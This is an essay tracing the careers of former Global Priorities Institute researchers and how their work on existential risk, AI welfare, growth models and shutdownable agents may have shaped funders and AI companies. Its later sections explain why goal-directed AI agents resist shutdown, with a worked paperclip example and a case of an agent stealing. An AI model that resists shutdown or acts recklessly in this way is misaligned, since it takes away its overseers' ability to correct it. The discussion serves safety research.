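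Tereick's profile lists him as leading the forecasting fund, but the latest public copy dates from February 2026, a month before the fund became inactive, so his current duties are uncertain. The funder kept making forecasting grants and may still be interested in his expertise.

Of the three careers, Tereick's is the strongest evidence that time at the institute made a difference. He was interested in forecasting before he came to Oxford, which suggests a selection effect. But his doctoral work was on methods in general, and he applied them to existential risk while at the institute. The funder then put him in charge of a team in its catastrophic risks division. The institute may well have made him a stronger candidate for that job, though it did not create the job or the funder's interest in forecasting.

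Tereick writes on his website that he left academic research in 2023 and that most of his projects are inactive. If those projects affect the funder's decisions, they probably do so mainly through him rather than through his papers.

### The funder's own research on priorities

As far as their profiles show, none of the three worked on the funder's prioritization team for global catastrophic risks, whose task most resembled the institute's. This team, which was separate from the prioritization team in global health, worked on comparing grants for AI with grants for biosecurity and made rough estimates of the cost-effectiveness of grants in different areas. It also considered surveying senior staff about when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe, because the funder had no official view on either question.

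The funder closed this team in mid-2025, at about the time the institute closed. The team's leader in its last year said publicly that it had never found a settled role. Despite its name, it did little prioritizing among causes. The staff who made AI and biosecurity grants knew their fields better and had more contacts, so the team ended up helping them with assorted projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. Senior managers decided that the team was not on track to answer their most important questions and that its members could do more good elsewhere.

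The global health team had an easier task. It could take an unfamiliar disease, read the research and estimate what a grant would achieve. It was still doing this in December 2025, when the funder's newsletter announced its short study of hepatitis D. There is no comparable body of trials for deciding whether the next $10 million should go to AI or to pandemic prevention, and much of the answer depends on assumptions about the future that informed people dispute. The institute hoped academic research could clarify such questions. The funder had money to spend on answering them but could not make a dedicated team work.

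A second research group, which studied large questions about the future of AI, wound down later in 2025 because its members left for other jobs. Berger's letter names three long-serving staff who left that year after working on AI strategy. One was Joseph Carlsmith, the former visitor to the institute who now works at Anthropic. Berger suggested that Forethought, which MacAskill co-founded, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were good places for such research.

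The departures left the funder with a problem that affects whether papers can influence it. Berger wrote that it increasingly needed researchers who could turn outside work into plans for grants. He gave the example of a good theoretical paper on using AI labour to make AI safer, which would still be far from a funding plan. Rebuilding an AI research team was a possible priority for 2026.

On this account, even a paper that the funder's staff read and admire may change nothing until someone there works out what to fund. Berger was discussing AI strategy rather than academic philosophy, but if plain advice about AI needs such a person, an article on the ethics of tiny probabilities surely needs one even more. That person need not come from the institute. People like Tereick and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan are well placed to do this work, although their known duties were mostly running grants rather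 than reading the literature for others.

### From the funder to the institute

The institute also had an adviser from the funder. In June 2022 its board of advisers had ten members besides the chair, and only one of them, Luke Muehlhauser, was listed as working for the funder. He joined the funder in 2015 and now runs its grants for AI governance and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. Before that, he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

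His interest in AI therefore came years before the institute opened. If he and the institute's researchers later agreed about AI, he is at least as likely to have influenced them as the reverse. Muehlhauser, an adviser to the institute, also led the AI governance team that had managed the forecasting grants before Tereick took them over. This connection may have made it easier for Tereick and the funder to find each other, though Tereick's research made him an obvious candidate anyway.

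Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator for its 2018 grant to the institute. A grant investigator is the staff member who examines a proposal and recommends a decision. Beckstead later published an article with Teruji Thomas, one of the institute's senior fellows, and the institute's closing page includes it among the publications.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, is about how to compare a safe option with a small chance of something vastly better. Suppose you are certain to receive a modest benefit, and someone offers to make it ten times larger if you accept a 1 percent cut in your chance of getting it. This sounds like a good trade. The person then keeps making the same offer. After 1,000 trades the prize is unimaginably large, but your chance of receiving it has fallen to about one in 23,000. More trades can make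 that chance as small as you like.

All three possible responses are unattractive. You can accept every trade and conclude that the final gamble is better than the sure benefit you started with. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that recommend this reckless. You can refuse a trade at some point, giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timid. Or you can hold that each trade is an improvement but the final gamble is no better than the sure benefit. That requires rejecting the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

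The puzzle is relevant to philanthropists because some arguments for working on existential risk multiply a small change in probability by an immense number of future lives. Someone who rejects reckless theories has to explain why those arguments are different or give them less weight. The article does not settle which of the three responses a funder should choose.

Thomas explained in a talk that the paper grew out of a chapter of Beckstead's doctoral thesis and that the main ideas were Beckstead's. Beckstead finished the thesis in 2013, five years before the institute opened. If a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving cites the published version, the institute will appear to have influenced the funder, but the argument began with someone who later worked for that funder.

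The institute still contributed, because Thomas helped turn a thesis chapter into an article in *Noûs*, a leading philosophy journal, where other academics could read and criticize it. That may have made the argument better and more widely known. However, a shared idea is poor evidence about the direction of influence unless one knows who had it first.

### The FTX Future Fund and smaller funders

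Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Future Fund, a second large funder with ties to the institute. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the fund in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. MacAskill advised it while he was a senior research fellow at the institute and chair of its advisory board, and the fund's small team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a research affiliate of the institute.

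The fund ended in November 2022, less than nine months after it began, when FTX went bankrupt and the whole team resigned. Any lasting effect on AI priorities would have to come from the projects it paid for or from the later work of the people involved.

MacAskill and Aschenbrenner joined the fund without leaving the institute. The institute's staff page from June 2022, in the middle of the fund's short life, lists both of them. They could bring ideas from one organization to the other without changing jobs, so a list of departures would omit them. For those few months, MacAskill, the institute's senior fellow with the closest links to effective altruism, was also advising a major new donor on where to give. That was a more direct connection to a funder than any of the three economists, except perhaps Oehlsen, had while at the institute.

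Any of the 17 former staff whose destinations are unknown could be at a smaller funder such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. This is far less than Coefficient Giving's total, but an adviser may have more influence over each decision at a small organization.

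## Researchers who moved to AI institutes and AI companies

As far as public records show, three former staff members of the Global Priorities Institute work at AI organizations: William MacAskill at Forethought, Patrick Butlin at Eleos AI and Adam Bales at Google DeepMind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a research affiliate, went to OpenAI and now runs an investment fund. All four had written about AI or existential risk before they took these jobs, but it is less clear how much the institute contributed to their interest.

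### William MacAskill and Forethought

MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford before he became a senior research fellow at Forethought, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. His subjects have changed a good deal. The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists two of his books and 11 of his papers and reports, none under a heading about AI. They cover general questions such as moral uncertainty (how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right), the importance of the distant future and the best time for a philanthropist to give.

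He has 14 pieces on Forethought's website dated between January and June 2026, and nine have "AI", "AGI" or "intelligence explosion" in the title. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow if AI took over the work of improving AI.

Five of the nine, all dated 26 January, belong to a series on international AI projects. They include a paper on what a shared project to develop AGI should look like and another, written with Rose Hadshar, on AGI and world government. MacAskill wrote two more with Tom Davidson in March, both about AI character, meaning an AI system's values and habits of behaviour. One proposes that AI should sometimes be "proactively prosocial".

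The work closest to his old research is *Better Futures*, a series on the case for improving the future as well as avoiding extinction. All five pieces are dated 3 August 2025, three days after the institute closed, so he must have done most of the work while it was still open. He was also writing about AI before he changed jobs. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* discussed how advanced AI might lock in one society's values.

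He has also returned to the question of when effort counts most, now applying it to AI. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", one of the papers on the closing page, he doubted that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. In January 2026 he and Mia Taylor published "Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage", which is about whether people can do more good by planning for powerful AI to arrive soon.

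I hesitate to credit the institute with MacAskill's move to AI. He co-founded it, so its agenda reflected his interests from the start. His colleagues there criticized his arguments for seven years, which probably improved the arguments, but he might well have moved to AI wherever he had worked.

The institute's staff did not move to Forethought as a group, although both organizations were in Oxford, were concerned with the long-term future and had MacAskill as a co-founder. Forethought's *About us* listed 14 people in November 2026, nine of them researchers, and MacAskill is the only one who appears on either of the institute's staff lists. None of the eleven other senior and postdoctoral researchers who were at the institute in early 2025 is on Forethought's team.

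The team list could miss looser ties because it leaves out Forethought's affiliates and fellows, and anyone who joined after July 2025 and left before November 2026. Elliott Thornley, for instance, wrote a paper with MacAskill in 2026 but was not on the team. But the list includes only one former colleague, and a group move would have added several.

In *Careers*, Forethought compares its style and focus to those of the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which studied the future of AI until its members left in 2025. Forethought's staff have backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. They usually publish reports on Forethought's own website, whereas researchers at the Global Priorities Institute wrote mainly for academic journals.

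Forethought has a more direct route to AI companies than the institute had. One staff member works on turning research into action, for example by giving companies feedback on their policies and helping to draft legislation. This person also works with frontier AI companies on ways to check their systems for secret loyalties, where an AI covertly serves a particular person or group. MacAskill's papers on AI character could reach a company this way within weeks, and Forethought would then deserve part of the credit for employing someone to introduce them.

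### Three researchers on AI welfare

AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have, or could come to have, interests of their own, so that people could harm or benefit them. Patrick Butlin, Bradford Saad and Lucius Caviola all worked on it at the institute, but they did not all move to the same organization afterwards.

Butlin is senior research lead at Eleos AI, according to *Patrick Butlin*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. In 2023 he led a team of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers that published a report on consciousness in AI, according to GESDA's *Patrick Butlin* (2025). The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists his later papers but not that report, which suggests that he did the work elsewhere. He probably already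 specialised in AI consciousness when the institute hired him.

Caviola was a senior research fellow at the institute from 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor in the social science of AI at the University of Cambridge. The staff records did not identify this destination. The post includes directing a lab on digital minds. Caviola also leads Cambridge Digital Minds, which the Institute for Technology and Humanity describes as an initiative on the social, ethical and governance questions that such minds raise.

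Including this post, the destinations of 15 of the 31 staff are known, and ten of those are at universities. But by subject, Caviola belongs with the people who went into AI.

The institute may have made a difference to Caviola's career. Caviola finished a doctorate on the psychology of people's attitudes to animals in 2019. The institute's closing page lists eight psychology papers under AI and digital minds, and Caviola is an author of them all. Two years of paid research produced a record that would help someone get a job in the social science of AI.

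Caviola's interest may still have come from elsewhere. In 2022–2023, before joining the institute, Caviola was a visiting researcher at New York University with Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on animal and AI welfare. Studying how people decide which animals matter could also have led Caviola to ask the same about machines.

I count Saad's destination as unknown. An Oxford University page copied in June 2026, 11 months after the institute closed, lists him as a senior research fellow in philosophy. Oxford may have kept him on, or nobody may have updated the page, as seems to have happened with Andreas Mogensen's.

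Of the three, Saad changed subjects most clearly. His early research was on consciousness and on how mental states can cause physical events. By 2024, when he was at the institute, he had been thinking more about digital minds, catastrophic risks and the long-term future, according to OxPSAI, an Oxford programme in which small teams worked on research projects. A philosopher already turning to these subjects would have been more likely to apply to the institute, so his years there may have contributed to the change without starting it.

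Four philosophers on the institute's staff, Saad, Bales, Thornley and Mogensen, led the OxPSAI projects. The teams met weekly, and most participants with relevant expertise took on small projects of their own. The four could therefore pass on what they knew about AI to people who might later take jobs in the field, without leaving the institute.

### "Taking AI Welfare Seriously"

While at Oxford, Butlin co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024). The report argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by about 2035, but it does not claim that any definitely will.

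They give two arguments for this conclusion. The first is that being conscious is enough to matter morally for one's own sake, that certain kinds of computation may be enough for consciousness, and that AI systems may soon perform them. One candidate is a global workspace, a mechanism that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. The second argument replaces consciousness with robust agency, which might consist of certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions.

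Neither route needs its premises to be probable. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that consciousness is enough to matter morally, gives a 25 percent chance to the theory that a global workspace is enough for consciousness, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI system will have one by 2035. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent chance that such a system will matter morally, although this person thinks the theory of consciousness is probably false. (The figures are only an illustration.)

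Whether a 10 percent chance calls for action depends on how demanding the action is. Long and colleagues recommend that AI companies take three fairly undemanding steps: acknowledging that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, starting to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and preparing policies for treating them with appropriate concern. More demanding steps would be harder to justify, because mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. People might mistreat an enormous number of beings that matter, or they might make sacrifices for machines that feel nothing, so "err on the side of caution" offers little guidance.

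Of the report's ten authors, only Butlin was from the institute, which included the report among its publications. Three others worked on it at Eleos AI and four at NYU, including Sebo and the philosopher David Chalmers. Kyle Fish, one of the three from Eleos, joined Anthropic in the autumn of 2024. Butlin later joined Eleos.

The report makes recommendations to AI companies, and one of its authors, Fish, works at Anthropic. An engineer there who wants to know how to assess a system for signs of consciousness can read the relevant chapter or ask Fish, who can ask Butlin about the details. Fish can cite the report to colleagues, and having Fish there makes it harder for the company to ignore. I would count Fish and the report as a single channel of influence, since nobody could say how much each contributed to a later decision at Anthropic.

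The other authors also had links to the institute. Sebo and Chalmers worked with Caviola on a survey about whether AI systems can have experiences, and the report cites a paper by Saad and Adam Bradley. If a company adopted an idea from this group, it would be hard to tell whose idea it was.

The report probably did not start Anthropic's interest in AI welfare, since Fish joined the company before it came out in November 2024, though drafts may have circulated earlier. Long and colleagues also note that Sam Bowman, who leads safety research at Anthropic, had recently argued in a personal capacity that the company should lay the groundwork for commitments on AI welfare. Google had also advertised for a scientist to study machine consciousness among other topics. The institute contributed one of the report's ten authors.

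### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's views on AI have reached a larger audience than those of most people who have been connected with the institute. Goldman (2025) reports in a *Fortune* profile that Aschenbrenner enrolled at Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19. While a student there, he interned at the institute and co-founded the university's effective altruism group. He later worked at the FTX Future Fund until it collapsed.

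In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He replied that he had shared a harmless document with three outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

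Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI would arrive much sooner than most people expected, and launched an investment fund with the same name. Founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around.

The fund managed more than $1.5 billion in October 2025, and by February 2026 its filings showed about $5.5 billion in US shares and related holdings, according to Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. By the summer the fund had passed $20 billion.

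Much of that growth depended on borrowed money. The fund reportedly had about four dollars invested for every dollar of its own (Stanciuc 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*). When AI infrastructure shares fell in July, its lenders demanded repayment, and it had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel, another investment firm. It lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

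The fund's latest reported size is more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, 19 November 2026, citing the *Financial Times*). The loss has not made Aschenbrenner more cautious about AI's timing. His investor letter that month forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*).

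The Anthropic stake alone is about five times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, but the two are hard to compare because a grant can pay for research that would not otherwise happen, while Anthropic could almost certainly have found another buyer for its shares. The essay seems more likely than the fund to have changed what other people did about AI.

### The model in "Existential Risk and Growth"

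At the institute, Aschenbrenner worked on whether economic growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely. He started on this question before he had any published link to the institute. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) gives his address as Columbia and thanks the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism for support, and the economist Philip Trammell for mentoring him. The institute published a version as a working paper in 2020, and Trammell co-authored a later version.

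The 2019 paper has a formula for the hazard rate, which is the risk of an existential catastrophe at a given time:

$$\delta_t = \delta \, C_t^{\varepsilon} \, H_t^{-\beta}$$

*C* is total consumption, and *H* is the total amount of safety goods, such as better locks on nuclear weapons. The constant *δ* sets the overall level of risk. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and *β* measures how strongly safety goods lower it. If both *C* and *H* double, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 to the power *ε* − *β*. So if *β* is larger than *ε*, a growing economy becomes safer even when it spends the same share on safety. If *ε* is larger, it becomes more dangerous unless that share rises.

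Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, simplify the model and begin without any safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe depends on the hazard rate added up over all future time:

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt}$$

This explains the claim that faster growth can be safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, and faces almost no risk afterwards. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts only 25 years at the same annual hazard rate, so the total hazard is 0.25 and the chance of survival is about 78 percent.

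Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this version of the model. If technology stays at a dangerous level forever, the same small risk recurs every year until a catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

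So far, the argument assumes that the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend this assumption by adding a policy choice, *x*, between 0 and 1. It is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. A lower *x* stands for sacrifices such as banning a risky way of producing something or paying for pandemic detection. If *A* is the level of technology, consumption is *A* times *x*, and the hazard rate becomes:

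$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta} \, A_t^{\alpha} \, x_t^{\beta}$$

The paper assumes that *α* is positive, so new technology always raises the risk if policy stays the same. It also assumes that *β* is greater than both *α* and 1, which means restraint is powerful enough for a richer society to become safer and still consume more.

For example, let *α* be 1 and *β* be 2, and suppose technology becomes 16 times as productive. With no change in policy, the hazard rate also rises 16-fold. If society cuts *x* to an eighth of its earlier level, the hazard rate falls to 16/64, or a quarter, of its earlier level, and consumption still doubles.

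A society would accept such a cut because, as people get richer, another holiday matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their holidays matters more. Safety is therefore like a luxury that people buy more of as their income rises. While they are poor, they take risks for the sake of growth, and the hazard rate rises. Once they are richer, they spend more on safety and the hazard rate falls. Faster growth makes that fall start sooner. This holds even if people care little about the distant future, provided that the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

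### Objections and later uses

The result applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up. The hazard rate is *A* times *x*, and *x* falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. AI could easily follow this pattern, with companies releasing more powerful systems faster while research on controlling them continues at its old pace.

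Another problem is that some risks come from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of the first version, a reader imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. The model kept the risk constant during that time, but the reader expected the risk to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

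The 2024 paper partly accepts this. If each new technology is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, then faster growth makes the pulls come sooner without changing the odds, and stopping growth avoids the later ones. Building the first superintelligent AI looks more like this kind of one-time risk than like the continuing risk of living with nuclear weapons for 50 years, so I think this is the most serious difficulty in applying the model to AI.

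A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related concern, that the argument fails if the risk from AGI peaks very high. In the simple model, a high peak doesn't reverse the result, because moving faster shortens the time spent at every level of risk. The result does reverse if people could use extra time to lower the peak, for example by solving a safety problem before anyone builds the system. The same commenter points out that most people who worry about existential risk are trying to increase spending on safety, and few are trying to slow growth.

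In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) are more careful about speed. They write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster technological progress both raises consumption and reduces total risk, but above it those two goals conflict. The paper's lesson for AI therefore depends on whether AI is already advancing faster than this rate, which is what people who disagree about AI are disputing.

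The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* uses the model to argue for speeding up AI, on the grounds that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 leaves less time exposed to the risk. The essay leaves out the condition that safety work must speed up as well. It is still a clear case of the paper channel, since a reader used the institute's research to argue about AI policy.

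*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, treats the hazard formulas as suited to an economy that people still control. If AI systems ran the economy, they might lock in their values before anyone realized that growth was raising the danger, and then nobody would make the sacrifices that the model relies on. This weakens the defence based on wealth, which assumes that whoever makes policy wants humanity to survive.

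### The essay and the growth argument

Aschenbrenner's essay seems to rest on a different argument from the growth model. Goldman describes its core as the scaling curves, which show AI getting more capable as companies train it with more data and computing power. Aschenbrenner summarizes it on his website as running from trends in deep learning to the international situation. Neither description includes the idea that faster growth lowers total risk, though the 165-page essay may touch on it. The essay is famous for its forecast of when AGI will arrive, which the growth model does not address.

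Aschenbrenner's other writing also suggests that he did not simply apply the growth model to AI. "The Risks of Stagnation", a magazine article, made the case for growth to general readers. But in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen about AI risk, he rejected both a permanent lockdown and unrestricted AI development. He also complained in a post that far too few people were working on AGI alignment.

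A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the essay's ideas were already common wisdom inside frontier AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them very well. If so, he probably picked up the main ideas at OpenAI and from friends in the industry. The institute had given him a respected co-author and practice in writing about existential risk. His career is impressive, but it is weak evidence that he brought the institute's ideas to his later work.

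### Philosophers at AI companies

Adam Bales is a better example of someone who took the institute's work to an AI company. The closing page lists five of his papers, four under risks from AI and one under digital minds, including "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" and "Against Willing AI Servitude". He wrote on these subjects while working at the institute and then moved to Google DeepMind, which could judge him on research the institute had paid for.

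Bales is the only former staff member with a known post at one of the three leading companies. No former staff are known to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. The actual numbers could be higher, because 16 of the 31 staff have no known destination. Among people with looser ties to the institute, Aschenbrenner, an affiliate, left OpenAI in 2024, and Joseph Carlsmith, a former visitor, is at Anthropic.

Other philosophers joined the same companies by different routes. In *Digital Minds*, Parrack describes Carlsmith as a researcher and philosopher at Anthropic. Carlsmith came from the AI strategy group at Coefficient Giving, and his years there are more likely to have led to the job than a visit to the institute.

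Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has no known connection with the institute. Kasirzadeh finished a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2021 and lists earlier posts at Google Research, the University of Edinburgh and the Australian National University.

Kasirzadeh and Bales work on similar questions. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risks, which strike in a single event, and accumulative ones, which build up gradually. Bales has a paper on AI as part of a "polycrisis", in which several crises make one another worse. Google DeepMind evidently didn't need the institute to train a philosopher with these interests. If Bales had never worked in Oxford, the company might have hired someone else with a similar record, or Bales might have built that record at another university.

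Kasirzadeh is also an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so a philosopher can work for a frontier AI company without giving up an academic career. A university's staff page may not list all of its researchers' jobs.

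## Researchers who stayed in universities

Since 2025, at least four people with ties to the Global Priorities Institute have worked on AI without leaving their universities: the philosophers Elliott Thornley, David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, and the economist Philip Trammell. Thornley designs AI agents that would let people switch them off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting agents to resist being switched off, including Thornley's, are weak.

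| Name | Latest known post | Recent work on AI | Known link to a funder or AI organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt | Two papers in June 2026 | Not known |
| Jacob Barrett | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt | Co-edited a book with chapters on AI | Not known |
| Christian Tarsney | Researcher, Texas at Austin | Paper on AI and power, 2025 | Not known |
| Mattie Toma | Assistant professor, Warwick | Not known | Not known |
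| Philip Trammell | Stanford | Paper on growth and existential risk, 2025 | Co-author runs an AI investment fund |
| Eva Vivalt | Assistant professor, Toronto | Not known | Not known |
| Hilary Greaves | Professor, Oxford | Co-edited the same book as Barrett | Chapter with MacAskill, now at Forethought |
| Elliott Thornley | National University of Singapore | Several papers | Paper with MacAskill for Forethought |

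A person marked "not known" may well have written about AI or advised a funder. All positions except Vivalt's and Thornley's come from the Global Priorities Institute's staff page of early 2025, and some of these people may have moved since.

Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Barrett. It includes chapters by Joseph Carlsmith on power-seeking AI and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales on deceit and power in machine learning. Carlsmith is now at Anthropic and Bales at Google DeepMind, so the book gives its three editors a limited link to AI companies. Greaves's chapter with MacAskill makes the general case for longtermism. They wrote it while both were at the institute, so it is weak evidence of a current link to Forethought.

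Tarsney's "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" appeared in 2025. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) studies how readily AI agents pursue goals that are useful mainly as a means to other goals, and it cites Tarsney's paper.

Trammell's career is hard to classify by employer. He was a scholar and later an affiliate of the institute, and a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation. By early 2025 he was at Stanford. None of these posts was at an AI organization, but he mentored Leopold Aschenbrenner and was still revising "Existential Risk and Growth" with him in 2025, after Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI. Any effect Trammell had on AI priorities could have come through Aschenbrenner as easily as through his own jobs.

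### Elliott Thornley's route into AI

Thornley, a former Parfit Scholar, returned to the institute as a postdoctoral fellow in 2023, after a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He then became a postdoctoral associate at MIT, according to *Elliott Thornley*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. By October 2026 he was at the National University of Singapore. Including him, 16 of the 31 former staff have known destinations, and 11 of those 16 are at universities.

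Elliott Thornley's early papers were mostly about population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. His University of Oxford page lists three on the subject between 2021 and 2023. His first paper on the shutdown problem followed in October 2023, according to his list of posts on the EA Forum. He had a fellowship at an AI safety organization before his postdoctoral post, so the post probably gave him time to develop an interest he already had, which may have begun during his years as a scholar.

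### Agents that don't care when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that don't care how soon they are shut down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do little for its goal once it is off, and an agent trained to want shutdown might try to cause it.

POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST can prefer making five paperclips to making four if both trajectories are the same length. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips it makes in the long one.

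The agent has no preference between short and long trajectories, and this can remain true when one of them gains an extra paperclip, much as someone torn between two careers might stay torn if one paid a dollar more. If the agent regarded the trajectories as exactly equal, the extra paperclip would make it prefer one. Thornley's proposal allows preferences only between trajectories of the same length, similar to views in population ethics that allow comparisons only between outcomes with the same number of people.

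Real choices are harder because the agent can rarely be certain when it will be shut down. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to turn it off. By resisting, it gives up one paperclip but becomes much more likely to run for a second timestep.

| | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
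| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip instead of none if shutdown comes after one timestep, and three instead of two if it comes after two. The agent allows shutdown because that is better in both cases. Resisting would only make the later shutdown more likely, and the agent has no preference about when shutdown comes.

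This requires a further assumption, which Thornley defends with an example from an ice cream shop. If a wheel picks your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't give the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths shouldn't give up anything to make one length more likely. Since resisting nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, the agent should nearly always decide not to resist.

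With some more assumptions, Thornley proves a stronger result, which also covers cases where neither option is better in every column. Let *u*ᵢ be the value of an option if shutdown comes after *i* timesteps, and *p*ᵢ the chance that it does. The two kinds of agent then maximize different sums:

$$\text{ordinary agent: } \sum_i p_i u_i \qquad\qquad \text{Thornley's agent: } \sum_i u_i$$

In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves like someone who is certain they can't change when they will die. Such a person wouldn't bother to fight death but could still save for next year. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next timestep. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2, while waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits. This is why Thornley thinks these agents could be useful as well as safe.

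### Objections to the design

Someone certain that they couldn't affect when they die might also be reckless, and Thornley accepts that his agents would be. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. It will almost certainly keep running and earn another $100 if it works legally, but will almost certainly be shut down first if it steals. The expected totals are about $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late.

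Thornley replies that the thieving AI will at least let people turn it off, so they can retrain it to dislike theft and start it again. Developers would have to get its attitude to shutdown right the first time but could correct the rest of its values later. This is a real advantage if early mistakes do little harm, but a much smaller one if the first reckless act is a disaster.

Thorstad compares these agents to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail. The dodger forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay $10 to protect a car and returns to a smashed windshield. Thornley answers that the car owner would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than save the money and have it smashed. His agent has no such preference between a long run and a short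 one, so it has made no mistake by its own standards.

That reply defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad's main complaint is about its performance. The people who use the agent do care whether it runs long enough to earn the $100. He calls the loss when it doesn't a safety tax, and points out that this loss has no upper limit because the benefit of a longer run can be arbitrarily large.

Thorstad illustrates the tax with experiments that Thornley and several colleagues report in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing short and long games equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But an agent that could collect one coin in a short game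 and 100 in a long one would choose the short game half the time, and average about 50 coins instead of 100.

Thornley doesn't expect a deployed agent to toss a coin like this. He argues that outside training, each option leaves some chance of every length, as in the paperclip example, so the agent has a definite preference. But a deployed agent would still incur the tax by making reckless choices like the theft.

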